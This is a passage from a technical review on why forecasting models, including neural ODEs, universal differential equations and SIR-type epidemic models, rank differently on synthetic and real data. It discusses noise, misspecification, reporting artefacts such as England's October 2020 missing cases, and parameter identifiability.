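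The next test added Gaussian noise. Both models forecast well when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. At 0.3, the neural ODE's loss rose by more than 25% and its forecasts became much worse, especially for the predators, while the UDE's loss rose by about 10% and its forecasts remained reasonable. Predators average 1.5 over a cycle and prey average 4, so the same noise is relatively much larger for the predators. Devgupta and colleagues conclude that UDEs are more robust to noisy, real-world data.

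The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that correct knowledge of part of an equation helps when data are scarce or noisy. But the UDE's known terms were exactly right, and adding Gaussian noise to the data doesn't change that. A real prey population might grow more slowly when it becomes crowded. The UDE's first network could in principle learn that effect, since it receives $x$ and $y$, but it would have more to learn from the same data and would lose some of its advantage. Neither model could represent a birth rate that varied with the seasons, because neither receives time as an input.

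The two models also differed in architecture and training. The neural ODE had three layers of 100 units, while the UDE's networks had three layers of 10 and a different activation function. Devgupta and colleagues trained the UDE for at least 25,000 steps and the neural ODE for about 600. These steps are not equivalent, because the neural ODE's last 100 used a more powerful optimiser. The neural ODE also took longer to train, at 50 minutes against the UDE's 20. Nobody can tell from these results how much of the UDE's lead came from its known terms and how much from its size or training.

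A later study by an overlapping group of researchers is a little cleaner in this respect. In *Forecasting N-Body Dynamics*, Suriya, Joshi and colleagues (2025) simulated three bodies that attract each other by gravity, and chose the settings of both models through systematic searches. The UDE was built with velocity as the rate of change of position and the total acceleration of a body as a sum of pairwise interactions, so its network had to learn only the interaction. On clean data, the UDE forecast reliably after training on 20% of the 70 time points, while the neural ODE needed 90%. The gap is much wider than in the Lotka–Volterra study, perhaps because the UDE's known structure removes more of the problem, leaving one small rule that applies to every pair of bodies.

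Even so, this UDE failed when it had only 20% of the points and heavy noise. Suriya and colleagues used a single set of starting conditions, and the known structure in the model again came from the equations that generated the data. They ultimately aim to apply the models to real astronomical observations. Newton's laws are far safer to build into a model than an assumption about how people mix during an epidemic, so the advantage might well hold there.

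### Why a ranking can flip in either direction

The inverse crime explains why a model can look too good on synthetic data. To see when its lead will disappear, it helps to estimate how much of a model's error comes from having the wrong form and how much comes from fitting noise.

Ordinary regression is the simplest case. Suppose there are $n$ data points $y_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the true value and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent from point to point. A linear model with $p$ parameters can produce only some of the possible curves, and least squares picks the one closest to the data. In matrix form, the fitted values are $\hat y = Hy$, where $H$ projects the data onto the curves that the model can produce. The error is then

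$$f - \hat y = (f - Hf) - H\varepsilon$$

The first part is the distance between the truth and the model's best possible curve. It would remain even if the data had no noise. Its average square is the squared misspecification, $b^2$. The second part is the noise that the fit has absorbed. The noise spreads evenly over $n$ independent directions and the model can follow it in $p$ of them, so on average the fit absorbs a share $p/n$ of the variance. The two parts are at right angles, so their squares add up:

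$$\text{expected squared error above the noise floor} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n}$$

The noise floor is $\sigma^2$, the variance of the noise in a new observation.

In an invented example with 50 data points, a rigid model has 2 parameters and a flexible one has 20. If the noise variance is 0.05, the rigid model's noise term is $0.05 \times 2/50 = 0.002$ and the flexible model's is $0.05 \times 20/50 = 0.020$. The rigid model has the lower error until its squared misspecification exceeds the flexible model's by 0.018. If the noise variance is 0.2, the noise terms are 0.008 and 0.080, and this threshold rises to 0.072.

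Now suppose that the flexible model can reproduce the truth exactly, while the rigid model is either exactly right or has a squared misspecification of 0.04:

| | Noise variance 0.05 | Noise variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid model correct | Rigid 0.002, flexible 0.020 | Rigid 0.008, flexible 0.080 |
| Rigid model misspecified | Rigid 0.042, flexible 0.020 | Rigid 0.048, flexible 0.080 |

A synthetic test that uses the rigid model's own equations belongs in the top row, where the rigid model wins at either noise level. If the real process differs from those equations and the noise stays low, the flexible model wins. A test on clean data from another generator can start in the lower left cell, where the flexible model wins, but the rigid model will then win on noisier real data. If misspecification and noise both increase, from the top left cell to the bottom right, the rigid model still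 wins.

Models are usually more misspecified for real data than for synthetic test data, which favours flexible models, but real data are often noisier too, which favours rigid ones. Whether the synthetic ranking reverses on real data, and which kind of model benefits, depends on how these two increases compare, given the length of the series. At the higher noise level, the threshold falls from 0.072 to 0.018 when the series has 200 points instead of 50, so a flexible model can be worthwhile on a long series even if the data are noisy.

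In the Lotka–Volterra experiment, Devgupta and colleagues varied only the noise. The UDE's lead over the neural ODE grew as the noise increased, as one would expect from the formula for the more constrained model. The known terms were always correct, so the results cover only the top row of the table. The reversal on London's deaths was in the direction expected from added misspecification, but the London data differed from the simulated outbreaks in several respects, and the formula cannot identify which of them caused it.

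The formula is only a rough guide for the models in this field. It measures error at the same points where the model was fitted, whereas a forecast goes beyond them, and a flexible model can go badly wrong where it has no data. It also assumes independent noise. The number of weights in a neural network is not a usable value of $p$. Devgupta and colleagues count about 35,000 parameters in their neural ODE, for a series of 101 time points. Penalties on the weights, early stopping and the training method all limit how much noise a network can absorb, so its effective flexibility is usually far lower than its number of weights would imply. For sparse regression, noise in the estimated rates of change is a further complication.

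Nor can a modeller escape the trade-off by making the model simpler. When the data cannot determine all of a model's parameters, the usual remedy is to remove some of them, and *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (2025) warns that this can make misspecification worse. Its example is a growth model for the density $u$ of a population of cells:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = ru\left(1 - \left(\frac{u}{K}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

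Here $r$ is the growth rate at low density, $K$ is the density at which growth stops, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the transmission rate) controls how early crowding begins to matter. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 gives the logistic model and leaves one fewer parameter to estimate. But if the true value is 2, cells at half the maximum density still grow at 75% of their low-density rate, while the logistic model predicts only 50%. Fitting the logistic model therefore distorts the estimate of $r$ or $K$. The estimates may look more precise than they would if $\beta$ were also estimated, yet be further from the truth.

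### When the correct model lost

In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data* (2013), Perretti, Munch and Sugihara reported an exception to the advantage of sharing the generator's equations. They simulated four chaotic population models from ecology and fitted the correct equations to the resulting series, but simple methods that assumed no equations predicted the populations better. Such methods often look for earlier stretches of the record that resemble the present and base the forecast on what followed.

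Researchers who study chaotic systems call a test like this the perfect model scenario, because the system and the model are identical. *Rising Above Chaotic Likelihoods* (2014) shows that even in this scenario, finding good parameter values from a known starting state remains difficult, and is much harder than finding good estimates of the starting state from known parameters.

The simplest of the four models, and the one at the centre of the dispute that followed, is the logistic map:

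$$N_{t+1} = r\,N_t\left(1 - \frac{N_t}{K}\right) \times \text{random factor}$$

Here $N_t$ is the population at step $t$, $r$ the growth rate and $K$ the carrying capacity. Perretti and colleagues set $r = 3.7$ and $K = 1$. The random factor was very small, with a standard deviation of 0.005 on the logarithmic scale, but the measurement error was large, at 0.2. Because the map is chaotic, two populations that start at 0.40 and 0.41 reach 0.53 and 0.83 after ten steps, even without randomness.

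Perretti and colleagues used a Bayesian state-space model to estimate the parameters together with the true population at every step. Hartig and Dormann (2013) replied in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?* that this fitting method was at fault, not the equations.

Their explanation starts from what happens to a chaotic forecast in the long run. Suppose the population varies around its average with standard deviation $\sigma$. A forecast that always gives the average has a typical error of $\sigma$. A simulation with the correct parameters varies just as much as the real population but eventually loses all connection with it. The variances of the two then add up, and the typical error is

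$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$$

The correct model's error is about 41% larger than a flat line's. Choosing parameters by how well they reproduce one long series can therefore favour wrong values that give a stable population. Hartig and Dormann found this in the logistic map. The fitted values of $r$ were low enough to make the population stable, and the estimated measurement error was too high because it had to account for the variation that the model no longer produced.

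They then changed the fitting method. Each simulated series had 100 steps, the first 50 for fitting and the last 50 for evaluating forecasts. They cut the first 50 into ten segments of five steps, gave each segment its own unknown starting value, and estimated one set of parameters for all of them. Nearby trajectories have little time to separate within five steps. Across 50 simulated data sets, the new method nearly eliminated the bias, and its forecasts were only slightly worse than those made with the true parameters. It also needed less computation, with 300,000 sampling steps after warm-up instead of 5 million.

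In a second experiment, Hartig and Dormann varied $r$ between 3.2 and 3.9. The logistic map settles into regular oscillations at low values of $r$ and becomes chaotic at about 3.57. The original method's bias appeared as soon as the system became chaotic, and cutting the series into segments greatly reduced the bias.

Their reply is convincing about the logistic map but covers only part of the original claim. They did not refit the other three population models, though they expected the same remedy to work. They also did not rerun the model-free methods, but compared their own errors with the published ones and found theirs lower at short horizons. At long horizons, the wrong but stable parameters gave smaller errors than the true ones, so the ranking also depends on the forecast horizon. The reply does not address experimental data, which the original paper's title mentions alongside simulated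 data.

Perretti, Munch and Sugihara replied in *The true model myth*. The title refers to the gap between a real system and any model of it. *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, a later contribution to the debate, lists this gap as a separate reason for model-free methods to forecast better. The point is strong for real ecosystems, whose equations nobody has, but it does not defend the result for the simulated logistic map, where the true model existed and forecast well once it was fitted correctly. By then Hartig and Dormann were arguing about how to fit a correct equation, while Perretti and colleagues were arguing about what to do without one.

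*Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* gives another reason to favour equations, which is that their failures are easier to detect. After fitting a model, a researcher can simulate new series from it and check whether they resemble the data. If they do, the simulations also show how uncertain the forecasts are. The paper argues that model-free methods offer no comparable check. In the logistic map example, the inflated measurement error could have alerted an ecologist who knew roughly how accurate the counts were. But if the record is long enough, a researcher can also judge a model-free method's reliability by scoring its past forecasts against what happened, as in rolling-origin evaluation. The advantage of equations is therefore greatest when the series is short.

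*Forecasting and uncertainty quantification using a hybrid of mechanistic and non-mechanistic models*, by Lagergren, Reeder and colleagues, compares a mechanistic model, a model-free method and a hybrid of the two on data from cannibalistic flour beetles.

The dispute points to a third source of error, beyond the two in the regression formula. A model can have the right form and few parameters and still forecast badly because the fitting method misses good parameter values. The comparison of PINNs with MAGI supports this, since both received the correct equations and one forecast better than the other. A ranking on synthetic data therefore applies to a model together with its fitting method. If the correct model loses on data it generated, the fit is the first thing to check.

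### The author's choice of tests and rivals

The people who introduce a method usually also choose the generator, the noise, the length of the series, the score and the competing methods. These choices can favour their own work without any dishonesty, because they know their method's settings best and tend to stop looking for problems once it performs well.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the measured error of each varies by about 5% (one standard deviation) from one test to the next. If the author tries ten equally good versions of the new method and reports the best, its measured error will be 7.7% lower than the rival's on average. This assumes that the ten results vary independently. Versions of one method tend to succeed and fail together, so the gain would usually be smaller, but it would still come only from selection.

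The choice of test case can matter even more. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* reports that none of the 14 forecasting models consistently outperformed the others on the Covasim outbreaks, and that each was the best at some point and the worst at another. Some models did rank higher than others across all the outbreaks and forecast dates, but an author who chose a single forecast to show could have presented any of the 14 as the best.

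Weak baselines are another source of false progress. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the partial differential equations that describe fluids. Of 76 articles that reported beating a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. For example, a neural network may look fast next to a solver that is computing a far more accurate answer. They therefore call for comparisons at equal accuracy or equal running time, and against an efficient solver. They also found signs that researchers tend to leave unfavourable results unpublished.

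The 79% figure does not apply directly to epidemic forecasting, because solving a known equation quickly is a different task from predicting deaths. Some of the 60 methods might also have beaten a stronger rival. But weak rivals can mislead in forecasting too. A new forecaster that beats an untuned SIR model with a constant transmission rate may still lose to one with a changing rate, or to a forecast that simply repeats last week's figure. The comparison of PINNs with MAGI avoided this fault, because Wu and colleagues gave the losing method settings chosen with knowledge of the truth.

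Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, propose to remedy biased comparisons with studies whose main purpose is the comparison itself, by authors who favour none of the methods and who choose the data, scores and competitors by reasonable criteria. Even neutral authors can reach different rankings by making different defensible choices. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a comparison of methods for predicting patients' survival and found that the ranking depended heavily on the choice of data sets, the performance measure, the treatment of missing results and the way of averaging.

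Nießl and colleagues later asked why new methods often do worse when other people test them. In an experiment published in 2024, they took pairs of methods built for the same task and tested each with the study design from the paper that introduced the other. Three of the four methods performed worse than in their own papers, mainly because the data sets were different. The tasks came from genetics and the sample is tiny, so the proportion means little. The researchers point out that favouritism is only one possible cause. A method's inventors may be better at using it, and may have designed it for data unlike those in the second test.

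## What reported case counts contain that simulated series usually lack

Most simulated epidemics used to compare models supply the number of infections with some random error added. In a real outbreak, a health agency instead publishes the number of positive test results that reached its database in time. That number depends on patients, laboratories and computer systems as well as on the disease.

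### From an infection to a number in a table

When a COVID-19 infection is reported, the health agency adds it to the daily total about ten days after the person was infected. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) gives about five days from infection to symptoms and another five from symptoms to report, during which the person takes a test and a laboratory processes it. Many infections are never reported, because the person has no symptoms, does not seek a test or receives a false negative result. The same paper cites an estimate that only 13% of COVID-19 infections up to September 2020 became reported cases.

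Reported case counts can change after publication, as late results arrive and agencies correct errors. If an agency dates cases by the day of the swab, its figures for the last few days keep rising as more results come in. A real series may therefore differ depending on the day someone downloaded it, whereas a simulated series has only one version.

An observation model puts these steps into equations. Temfack and Wyse (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models*, used one for daily COVID-19 cases in Ireland from March to July 2022. They modelled four age groups. For a single population, the model is

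$$\mu_t = \omega_{d(t)}\, q \sum_{\tau=1}^{m} f_\tau\, n_{t-\tau}, \qquad C_t \sim \mathrm{NegBin}(\mu_t, r)$$

- $n_{t-\tau}$ is the number of people infected $\tau$ days before day $t$, which nobody observes.
- $f_\tau$ is the share of reports that arrive $\tau$ days after infection. The longest delay is $m$ days, and the shares add up to 1.
- $q$ is the reporting fraction, the share of infections that ever become reported cases.
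- $\omega_{d(t)}$ is the day-of-week factor, where $d(t)$ is the weekday of day $t$. The seven factors average 1.
- $\mu_t$ is the expected number of reports on day $t$, and $C_t$ is the number actually reported.
- $r$ is the dispersion, which controls how far the reports scatter around $\mu_t$ under a negative binomial distribution.

If 10,000 people catch the disease every day and the reporting fraction is 13%, the model's expected count is 1,300 reports on an average day and 1,040 on a Sunday with a factor of 0.8.

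The delay matters most when infections are rising or falling. Suppose they double every week and every report arrives exactly ten days after infection. Then 1,300 reports today reflect 10,000 infections ten days ago, and about 27,000 people are catching the disease today. Variation in the delay also blurs sudden changes. If half of all reports take 8 days and half take 12, and a lockdown halves infections overnight, daily reports stay at 1,000 for 8 days, then fall to 750, and reach 500 after 12 days.

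Temfack and Wyse estimated the day-of-week factors from 16 weeks of data by dividing each weekday's average count by the overall daily average. They point out that this assumes a stable weekly pattern, which may not hold if testing or reporting changes. They did not estimate the factors together with the epidemic's parameters, partly because doing so might make a reporting pattern look like a real change in transmission.

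Death counts arise in a similar way, except that the share of infections that are fatal replaces the reporting fraction, and the delays are usually longer. Rama and colleagues had to estimate the average delay between a death and its official notification in London, and allowed values from 7 to 35 days.

### How much the counts scatter

Under the Poisson distribution, the variance of a count equals its mean. The negative binomial distribution adds a second term:

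$$\mathrm{Var}(C_t) = \mu_t + \frac{\mu_t^2}{r}$$

For a mean of 1,000 and $r = 100$, the variance is $1{,}000 + 1{,}000^2/100 = 11{,}000$, so the standard deviation is about 105, compared with about 32 for Poisson noise. This extra scatter is called overdispersion, and it grows as $r$ gets smaller. Rama and colleagues used $r = 100$ for their main simulated outbreaks and $r = 50$ for a noisier set. At a mean of 1,000, $r = 50$ gives a standard deviation of about 145.

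Overdispersion makes large counts much less precise than they would be under Poisson noise. At a mean of 10,000, Poisson noise has a standard deviation of 100, or 1% of the mean. Negative binomial noise with $r = 100$ has a standard deviation of about 1,005, or 10% of the mean, and this percentage stays about the same at larger means.

*A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025) estimated the overdispersion in New Zealand's reported COVID-19 cases from April to July 2024, and its estimate for daily counts corresponds to an $r$ of about 91. When the model left out the day-of-week effect, $r$ fell to about 14. At a mean of 1,000 cases, this raises the standard deviation from 110 to 272, because the model treats a regular weekly pattern as random noise. Weekly totals gave an $r$ of about 125, but with only 14 weeks of data, anything from 26 to 1,000 was plausible.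 Rama and colleagues' choice of 100 therefore gave a reasonable amount of noise, and leaving out delays and changes in reporting was a more doubtful simplification.

Many other synthetic tests add independent Gaussian noise, which *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025) describes as the typical choice for measurement error. This noise fits counts badly if its standard deviation is the same throughout. A standard deviation of 105 may suit a mean of 1,000, but at a mean of 50 it would make almost a third of the counts negative. Some tests avoid this problem by making the noise proportional to the true value, as Loman and Baker (2025) do in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*. For large counts, proportional noise of 10% is much like negative binomial noise with $r = 100$.

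The assumption that errors are independent from day to day is hard to defend for reported case counts. A laboratory backlog makes one day's count too low and a later one too high. A shortage of tests lowers every count until the shortage ends. Averaging over many days reduces the effect of independent errors, but it does not correct for a shortage that lasts throughout those days. A simulation that switches from Gaussian to negative binomial noise still lacks this dependence between days if it draws each day's error separately.

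### Nearly 16,000 missing cases in England

A failed data transfer in England left 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October 2020 out of the published daily figures, according to Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020). England was reporting about 8,200 cases a day at the time, according to *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, so almost two days' worth of cases were missing.

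The United Kingdom reported 6,968 Covid-19 cases on 2 October 2020. That total was missing 4,786 cases, or 41% of the correct figure, according to Times & Star's *Glitch meant almost 16,000 Covid-19 cases went unreported*. The government added the missing cases over the next two days, publishing 12,872 cases on 3 October (Dawn, *Britain's coronavirus cases rise sharply to record level*, 2020) and 22,961 on 4 October.

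Taken at face value, these figures show cases more than tripling in two days. Without the late additions, 3 and 4 October averaged about 10,000 cases, slightly fewer than the corrected total of 11,754 for 2 October. Ordinary overdispersion could hardly have produced the spike. With a mean of 10,000 and $r = 100$, a count of 22,961 is almost 13 standard deviations above the mean.

The counts also depended on which date was assigned to each case. John O'Groat Journal's *What the daily figures on new Covid-19 cases do and don't tell* gives a seven-day average for 1 October of 8,688 by date of swab but 6,260 by date of report, 28% lower. The two averages had been similar at the start of September and drifted apart during the month, even before the late cases widened the gap. Longer reporting delays could explain the drift, as could faster growth with an unchanged delay.

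The failure may have affected the epidemic itself. Patients received their results as normal, but contact tracers received the cases late, so some contacts may have infected others before anyone told them to isolate. An observation model with a fixed delay cannot represent this because, in such a model, reporting has no effect on infections.

Some simulations do include realistic reporting. *Reservoir* (2026), a large simulated dataset for training and testing epidemic models, can include under-reporting that lessens over time, weekday effects, and delays that shorten during the outbreak. It can also group cases into laboratory batches of about 100, with a shared error for each batch and lower accuracy when the laboratory is busy. Each effect is switched on independently, so some simulated outbreaks have delays but no weekday pattern.

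### When conditions change

If the reporting fraction is constant, it has no effect on how fast reported cases appear to grow. If it changes, then, ignoring delays,

$$\text{growth rate of reports} = \text{growth rate of infections} + \text{growth rate of } q$$

If infections are steady but better access to tests raises the reporting fraction from 10% to 20% over two weeks, reported cases double, as they would in a growing epidemic with full reporting. Mielke and Christiansen (2023), in *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, note that Denmark carried out one-thirtieth as many PCR tests in autumn 2022 as in autumn 2021. The reporting fraction may have fallen by less, since the remaining tests may have gone to the people most likely to be infected.

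Transmission changes too. Mohammed, Karami and Chowell (2026), in *Comparing Bayesian and frequentist inference in biological models*, modelled Spain's first COVID-19 wave with a transmission rate that is constant until an intervention at time $t_0$ and then falls gradually:

$$\beta(t) = \beta_1 + (\beta_0 - \beta_1)\,e^{-k(t - t_0)}$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the rate before the intervention, $\beta_1$ the level it approaches afterwards, and $k$ the speed of the change. If $\beta_0 = 0.6$, $\beta_1 = 0.1$ and $k = 0.1$ per day, the rate is still 0.35 after one week. The formula is convenient but assumes that people respond to one event and do not relax later. But people may become cautious before a lockdown begins and tire of it before it ends.

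Infection and vaccination also reduce the number of susceptible people, while waning immunity and variants that evade it make more people susceptible again. In an SIR model, new infections are proportional to $\beta S I$, so a fall in contacts, which lowers $\beta$, and a rise in immunity, which lowers $S$, slow the epidemic in the same way. Several of these changes can happen together, as in Temfack and Wyse's Irish data, which come from a period when Omicron subvariants dominated and the government had relaxed its restrictions.

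If a model leaves out such a change, the effect may show up in its estimate of something else. In early 2020, many of New Zealand's cases were travellers who had caught the virus abroad. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* first treated every case as a local infection and estimated that the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects at a given time, peaked at 6.8. A second model, which separated imported from local cases and allowed for reporting noise, estimated a peak of 1.7. Most of the difference came from separating the imported cases.

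*Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026) describes a subtler mistake, in which a changing transmission rate is taken for "memory" in an SIR model. In models with memory, the rate of change depends on the epidemic's whole history. A parameter called the order measures the memory, and an order of 1 gives the ordinary SIR model. In simulations without any memory, a changing transmission rate could produce estimated orders below 1. These estimates improved the deviance, a standard measure of fit, by between about 200 and more than 1,000, when an improvement of about 4 is usually enough to justify one extra parameter. Fitting the model in daily steps could produce the same false result.

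### Different epidemics with the same reported cases

A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. It is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data could do so, and practically identifiable if the limited, noisy data at hand can. More data of the same kind will not make a structurally unidentifiable parameter identifiable.

Reported cases often fail the structural test. In *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model*, Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026) show that multiplying the reporting fraction and the transmission rate by any number, and dividing the initial numbers of susceptible, exposed and infectious people by the same number, leaves the data unchanged. The table applies this to an SIR epidemic in a city of one million, where an infection lasts five days on average ($\gamma = 0.2$ per day):

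| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting fraction | 10% | 50% |
| Susceptible at the start | About 1,000,000 | About 200,000 |
| Infectious at the start | 1,000 | 200 |
| Transmission rate $\beta$ per day | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| New infections per day at the start | 400 | 80 |
| **Reported cases per day at the start** | **40** | **40** |
| Basic reproduction number $R_0$ | 2 | 10 |
| Effective reproduction number at the start | 2 | 2 |
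| Total infected by the end | About 800,000 | About 160,000 |

Reported cases also match on every later day, and both epidemics end with about 80,000 reported cases. But in A the disease is moderately contagious and nearly everyone is susceptible, while in B it is extremely contagious and about 80% of people are already immune. A model could forecast the remaining cases perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of five about $R_0$ and the number of people infected. The effective reproduction number is the same in both, and Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen prove that it is identifiable even when the reporting fraction is unknown.

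The counts do set a lower limit on the reporting fraction. At 5%, the same data would require two million susceptible people, twice the city's population.

Hospital data do not distinguish A from B. If four people a day are admitted at the start, the risk of admission is 1% in A and 5% in B, and both fit the data. Mielke and Christiansen proved this for an SEIR model with hospital admissions. They also simulated the model with five age groups whose reporting fractions ranged from 56% to 99%. A second model that assumed full reporting gave identical positive tests, admissions and hospital occupancy. Reinfection can make such models distinguishable, because the number of recovered people then affects later infections.

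Knowing the initial state also helps. In Mohammed and colleagues' model, the reporting fraction and population size were not identifiable from reported cases unless the initial state was known. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) finds that the reporting fraction cannot be determined from early exponential growth, but gives conditions under which it can be determined from the later course of the outbreak. In the example, an antibody survey at the start would distinguish A from B, since it would find almost no immunity in one and about 80% in the other. However, participation in such surveys can be low. Mielke and Christiansen cite a Swedish screening study in which only about 17% of the people invited took part.

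Even without under-reporting, an SEIR model can fit the same data exactly with two different sets of parameters and initial numbers. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen simulated the number of infectious people with an average exposed period of 3.3 days and an infectious period of 10 days. Swapping the two periods and adjusting the initial numbers gave exactly the same curve, and about 80% of their one million starting guesses led to the wrong solution. In this case, simply comparing the initial number of susceptible people with the population would have exposed the mistake, because the wrong solution starts with more than twice as many susceptible people as the whole population.

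Under-reporting can also distort an otherwise identifiable quantity. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) finds that a common statistical model, in which each count depends on the previous one, underestimates the reproduction rate if it assumes full reporting, and that the error grows as more infections go unreported. This is probably because chance variation in which cases get reported weakens the link between successive counts.

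### Identifiability in hybrid neural models

Adding a neural network gives a model more ways to reproduce the same data. Loman and Baker show this for a substance $X$ that stimulates its own production and decays at rate $d$:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \mathrm{NN}(X) - d\,X$$

Suppose the true decay rate is 1. A model with a decay rate of 1.5 behaves identically if its network adds $0.5X$ to the true production rate. The data determine only the difference between production and decay, so fitting the model cannot identify the decay rate. If the modeller knows that production levels off at high values of $X$, restricting the network to do the same rules out the extra $0.5X$ and leaves only the true decay rate.

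A neural term reduces accuracy more in some models than in others. When Loman and Baker added a second measured substance, a UDE recovered the parameters and hidden behaviour almost as well as a model that started with the correct formula. In a model of insects with egg, larval and adult stages, replacing the formula for larval deaths with a network made the recovery of both much worse. All these tests used synthetic data with independent Gaussian noise of a known size, so recovery from real counts is probably harder.

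*Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto, 2026) tested hybrid models on simulated SIR epidemics with a changing transmission rate. The models were given only the number infected. A conventional hybrid model reproduced the epidemic curves with errors of at most 1.10%, but its estimate of the transmission rate was off by about 20%. The paper's own method selected a smaller network, with 8 adjustable parameters instead of 34, and estimated the transmission rate with an error of 0.16%.

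The width of the confidence intervals also depended heavily on the choice of data. The smaller model's widest interval was 1,757% with 60 measurements from one epidemic and still 474% with 80. When the 80 measurements came from two epidemics with different starting conditions, it fell to 17%. In a real outbreak, data from several cities may offer similar variety if the disease spreads in the same way in all of them.

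*Structure-Preserving Universal Differential Equations for Epidemic Dynamics* (Alsammani and Martcheva, 2026) gives an SEIR model two different rules for how transmission depends on the share of people infected. Both rules produce exactly the same epidemic over 400 days, yet $R_0$ is 1.99 under one and 0.80 under the other. The infected share stays between 3.0% and 6.7% throughout the simulation, and the two rules agree in that range. But $R_0$ depends on transmission when almost nobody is infected, which the data don't cover.

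An $R_0$ below 1 normally means that an infection cannot establish itself. Under the second rule, a small outbreak dies out, but one that starts at the simulated level persists. The two rules therefore lead to different predictions about whether reducing $R_0$ below 1 would eliminate the disease.

Alsammani and Martcheva designed these rules by hand, so the example does not show how often trained networks make such mistakes. The second rule requires transmission to change very steeply at low infection levels, so a modeller could exclude it by requiring a smoother relationship. They also assume exact data and known values for the other parameters. With reported cases, an unknown reporting fraction would add the ambiguity between epidemics A and B.

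### Animal counts and other observational series

Many of these features also occur outside epidemiology. For example, researchers often test predator–prey models on the record of lynx and hares from Canada. Mohammed and colleagues used 21 annual values from this record, covering 1900 to 1920. The number of animals is estimated from the pelts that trappers delivered to the Hudson's Bay Company. The share of animals caught plays the role of the reporting fraction, and it can change with the price of fur, the weather or the number of trappers. Changes in food supply or disease can also alter birth and death rates, just as behaviour and variants alter transmission.

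Hidden populations cause the same kind of ambiguity as hidden infections. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, hares die at a rate that depends on the predation rate multiplied by the number of lynx. If researchers counted only the hares, a model with twice as many lynx, each hunting half as effectively, would fit the counts equally well. Mohammed and colleagues found that counts of both species, or a known starting population for each, remove this ambiguity.

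Weekday patterns and reporting delays are more specific to disease surveillance. Annual pelt records have no weekday pattern, and a ten-day delay would hardly matter in them. However, animal counts also tend to be overdispersed, because animals live in groups and a survey may find a whole herd or miss it.

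## How noise, hidden states and changing conditions affect each model family

Noise, hidden variables and changing conditions harm some kinds of model much more than others, often at one particular step. For sparse regression, that step is estimating the rates of change, which are not measured directly.

### Sparse regression

The simplest estimate of a rate of change is a forward difference, the next measurement minus the current one, divided by the time $\Delta t$ between them. Suppose each measurement $y_i$ is the true value $x_i$ plus an independent error $\varepsilon_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

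$$\frac{y_{i+1} - y_i}{\Delta t} = \frac{x_{i+1} - x_i}{\Delta t} + \frac{\varepsilon_{i+1} - \varepsilon_i}{\Delta t}$$

The variances of the two errors add up to $2\sigma^2$, so the noise in the estimated rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/\Delta t$. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\Delta t = 0.1$, this is about 0.71. For a quantity that follows $\sin t$, the measurement noise is only 5% of the amplitude, but the noise in the slope is 71% of the steepest slope. Measuring twice as often doubles the noise in each estimate. Measuring less often reduces it, but the forward difference then misses changes within the longer interval.

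Noise also gets into the candidate terms. Fung (2025), in *Overcoming error-in-variable problem in data-driven model discovery by orthogonal distance regression*, points out that ordinary sparse regression treats these terms as exact and attributes all the error to the rates of change. But the method calculates terms such as $x^2$ from the same noisy measurements. If the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $(x + \varepsilon)^2$ is $x^2 + \sigma^2$, so noise raises the term's average as well as adding scatter. For example, if $x = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, the squared measurements average 1.09 instead of 1.

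Prokop and Gelens (2026), in *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology*, show that a little noise is enough to make the basic method fail. They simulated the Oregonator, a model of a chemical reaction in which three substances rise and fall in regular cycles. With clean data at intervals of 0.001 and a list of nine candidate terms, SINDy recovered the equations exactly, and these reproduced the cycles beyond the training data.

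With 5% Gaussian noise, the recovered equations no longer reproduced the cycles. They also failed when Prokop and Gelens removed one of the three substances from the data, leaving two, which is usually all that real experiments can measure. Adding candidate terms up to the eighth order did not help, because no combination of the two remaining variables could replace the missing one. The equations also failed when the candidate terms included only the three concentrations, without their products or squares.

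Close spacing helps on clean data, but it amplifies the noise in estimated rates of change. At intervals of 0.001, a forward difference multiplies the measurement noise by about 1,400. Other estimation methods handle noise better, so the Oregonator test shows a weakness of basic SINDy that not every later version shares.

### Repairs for noise

The weak form of sparse regression avoids differentiating the data. The modeller chooses a smooth function $\phi(t)$ that is zero at both ends of a time window, multiplies the equation by it and integrates over the window. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from the data to $\phi$:

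$$-\int \phi'(t)\, x(t)\, dt = \sum_k \xi_k \int \phi(t)\, \Theta_k(x(t))\, dt$$

Here $\Theta_k$ is a candidate term and $\xi_k$ its coefficient. The modeller knows $\phi$ exactly, so its derivative $\phi'$ contains no noise. In the example above, with a window of 2 time units (20 measurements) and $\phi = \sin^2(\pi t/2)$, the integral on the left is a weighted average of the rate of change over the window, and its noise is about 0.025 instead of 0.71. More frequent measurements now reduce the noise instead of increasing it.

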